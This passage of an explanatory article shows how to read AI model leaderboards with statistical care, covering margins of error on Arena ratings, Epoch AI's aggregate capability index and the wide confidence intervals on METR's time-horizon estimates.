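The difference is 7 points, with a margin of √(10² + 5²) ≈ 11, so Carbon's true lead could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 18 points. The gap is about 1.2 standard errors, so the votes favour Carbon but don't establish that it is ahead. This calculation treats the two errors as independent, which is only approximately true because the models share opponents.

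Arena's own rule leads to the same conclusion. Arena publishes a rank spread next to each rank, which shows the best and worst positions that the intervals allow. A model's worst position is one more than the number of other models whose upper limit is above its lower limit. Carbon's interval runs from 1,517 to 1,537. The upper limits of Argon and the next two models are above 1,517, so Carbon's spread is 1 to 4. Argon's spread is also 1 to 4, and Arena counts models with overlapping spreads as tied.

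However, the difference between two models' ratings can be statistically significant even when their intervals overlap. With margins of error of 10 and 5 points, the intervals overlap until the ratings are 15 points apart, but a difference of more than about 11 points is already significant. To compare two particular models, it is more accurate to calculate the margin of error of the difference between their ratings.

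Arena's summary at the top of the text board described Carbon only as "7 points above rank 2". Carbon would need about 18,000 votes before a 7-point lead exceeded the margin, and it does not seem to be gaining votes. It had 4,262 in the previous week's edition from IT之家 and seven fewer a week later, perhaps because a filter removed a few. Argon gained more than 1,600 in the same week. A leader with few votes also deserves extra caution, because luck is more likely to have helped the model at the top of a long list than one in the middle.

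Visitors voted for the answer they preferred, so there was no answer key to leak. Both models ran at the "High" setting, though such labels need checking. In one week's table, the third-placed model was Gemini 4 Neon (High), with 5,555 votes. In the next week's table, it was a "new" entry, Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh), with 5,611. The similar totals suggest that Arena corrected a label rather than testing another setting from scratch. The standings do not show how many private variants Google tested. Arena sells evaluations to AI companies, among others, but both models come from Google, so this gives little reason to suspect that it favours one over the other.

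Carbon's lead shrinks to one point on prompts about software and information technology (Arena, 2026). Even if the full 7-point lead were real, visitors would prefer Carbon's answer only 51% of the time. Arena lists a typical task as costing $0.05 with Carbon and $0.03 with Argon, so a buyer could reasonably choose Argon.

The order is even less informative further down the board, where all the models from fifth to tenth place were within six points of each other. Between the two weeks, Claude Fable 5.2 dropped from seventh place to eighth, swapping places with Claude Opus 4.6, because its rating fell by one point.

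Some neighbouring models on a leaderboard are clearly separated. Arena's agent board ranks models by how people respond to their work, using signals such as file downloads, expressions of disapproval and repeated requests. Claude Fable 5.2 led it with a net improvement of 27.4% ± 3.0, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 19.1% ± 2.1. The difference of 8.3 points is more than twice its margin of 3.6, so sampling noise is very unlikely to explain it. Readers still have to decide whether file downloads and repeated requests are good signs of useful work.

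### What an aggregate index adds and hides

Each leaderboard covers one kind of task, but the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's aggregate measure of language model capability, combines many benchmarks. It uses the method mentioned at the start for putting benchmarks on one scale, which estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models tested on both, much as Arena compares models that were never matched directly.

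An index that combines several tests is most useful for following progress over several years, because no single test can do that for long. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that MMLU scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to between 88% and 93% for all leading models since 2024, a range in which differences may be noise. An index can drop such a test and continue with harder ones. It also averages out some of the luck in individual results and is harder to raise by preparing for one test. Epoch AI used such an index to compare how long successive models stayed in first place. GPT-4 led for about a year, and o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months.

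For someone choosing a model for a particular job, the same averaging can hide the answer. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives these results from September 2026:

| | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. A mathematician would be right to prefer it on these figures, but a software company choosing by overall score alone would pick the model that did worse on software. This fits a longer pattern that Epoch AI reported in May 2026, in which Claude models had usually done better on software, and worse on mathematics, than their overall scores suggested, though the gap in mathematics had become small for some recent versions.

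The overall order also depends on the mix of tests. Suppose one model scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, and another scores 163 and 167. With equal weights, the first leads 167 to 165. If three quarters of the tests concern software, the second leads 166 to 165.5. Epoch's method is more complex than a weighted average, but the choice of benchmarks can still affect the order.

Epoch publishes a lower and an upper bound for each model's index, which help a reader judge whether a two-point lead is clear. These bounds may not cover errors that many of the underlying benchmarks share. For instance, if most of the benchmarks grade code only with hidden tests, the index won't reflect the faults that maintainers found, however many benchmarks it combines.

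### One point for 5 to 66 hours

METR's chart of time horizons shows a single point for each model. In early 2026, the point for Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. Lee notes that the chart seemed to show progress speeding up. But readers who moved the cursor over the Opus 4.6 point saw a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

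The upper limit is 13 times the lower one, or 3.7 doublings. METR estimated in January 2026 that the time horizon doubles every 131 days, and at that rate 3.7 doublings take about 16 months. The interval includes the estimate for GPT-5.2, about 6 hours. The true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 could have been close to that of GPT-5.2 or ten times as long, so readers could not tell from the chart whether progress had sped up.

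The interval was so wide because the tasks had become too easy. To estimate a horizon well, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of even the hardest tasks in the set, which took people about 30 hours. Because it failed few tasks, METR had little evidence of where its abilities ended, and the interval stretches much further above 12 hours than below it. METR's Joel Becker, who remembered the estimate as about 14.5 hours, told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed it to 8 or 20 hours.

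The ranking of two models can be more certain than either model's horizon. Both models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy task tends to raise both estimates, and comparing the models task by task cancels part of the error. Lee therefore treats it as known that Claude Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models, and treats only the size of the improvement as uncertain.

Harder tasks would narrow the interval, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR would have to find someone suitable who was willing to spend a month on it. The harder set that METR introduced later in 2026 relies mostly on estimated human times, which avoids much of the cost. However, an error in those estimates shifts the time horizon of every model measured with them.
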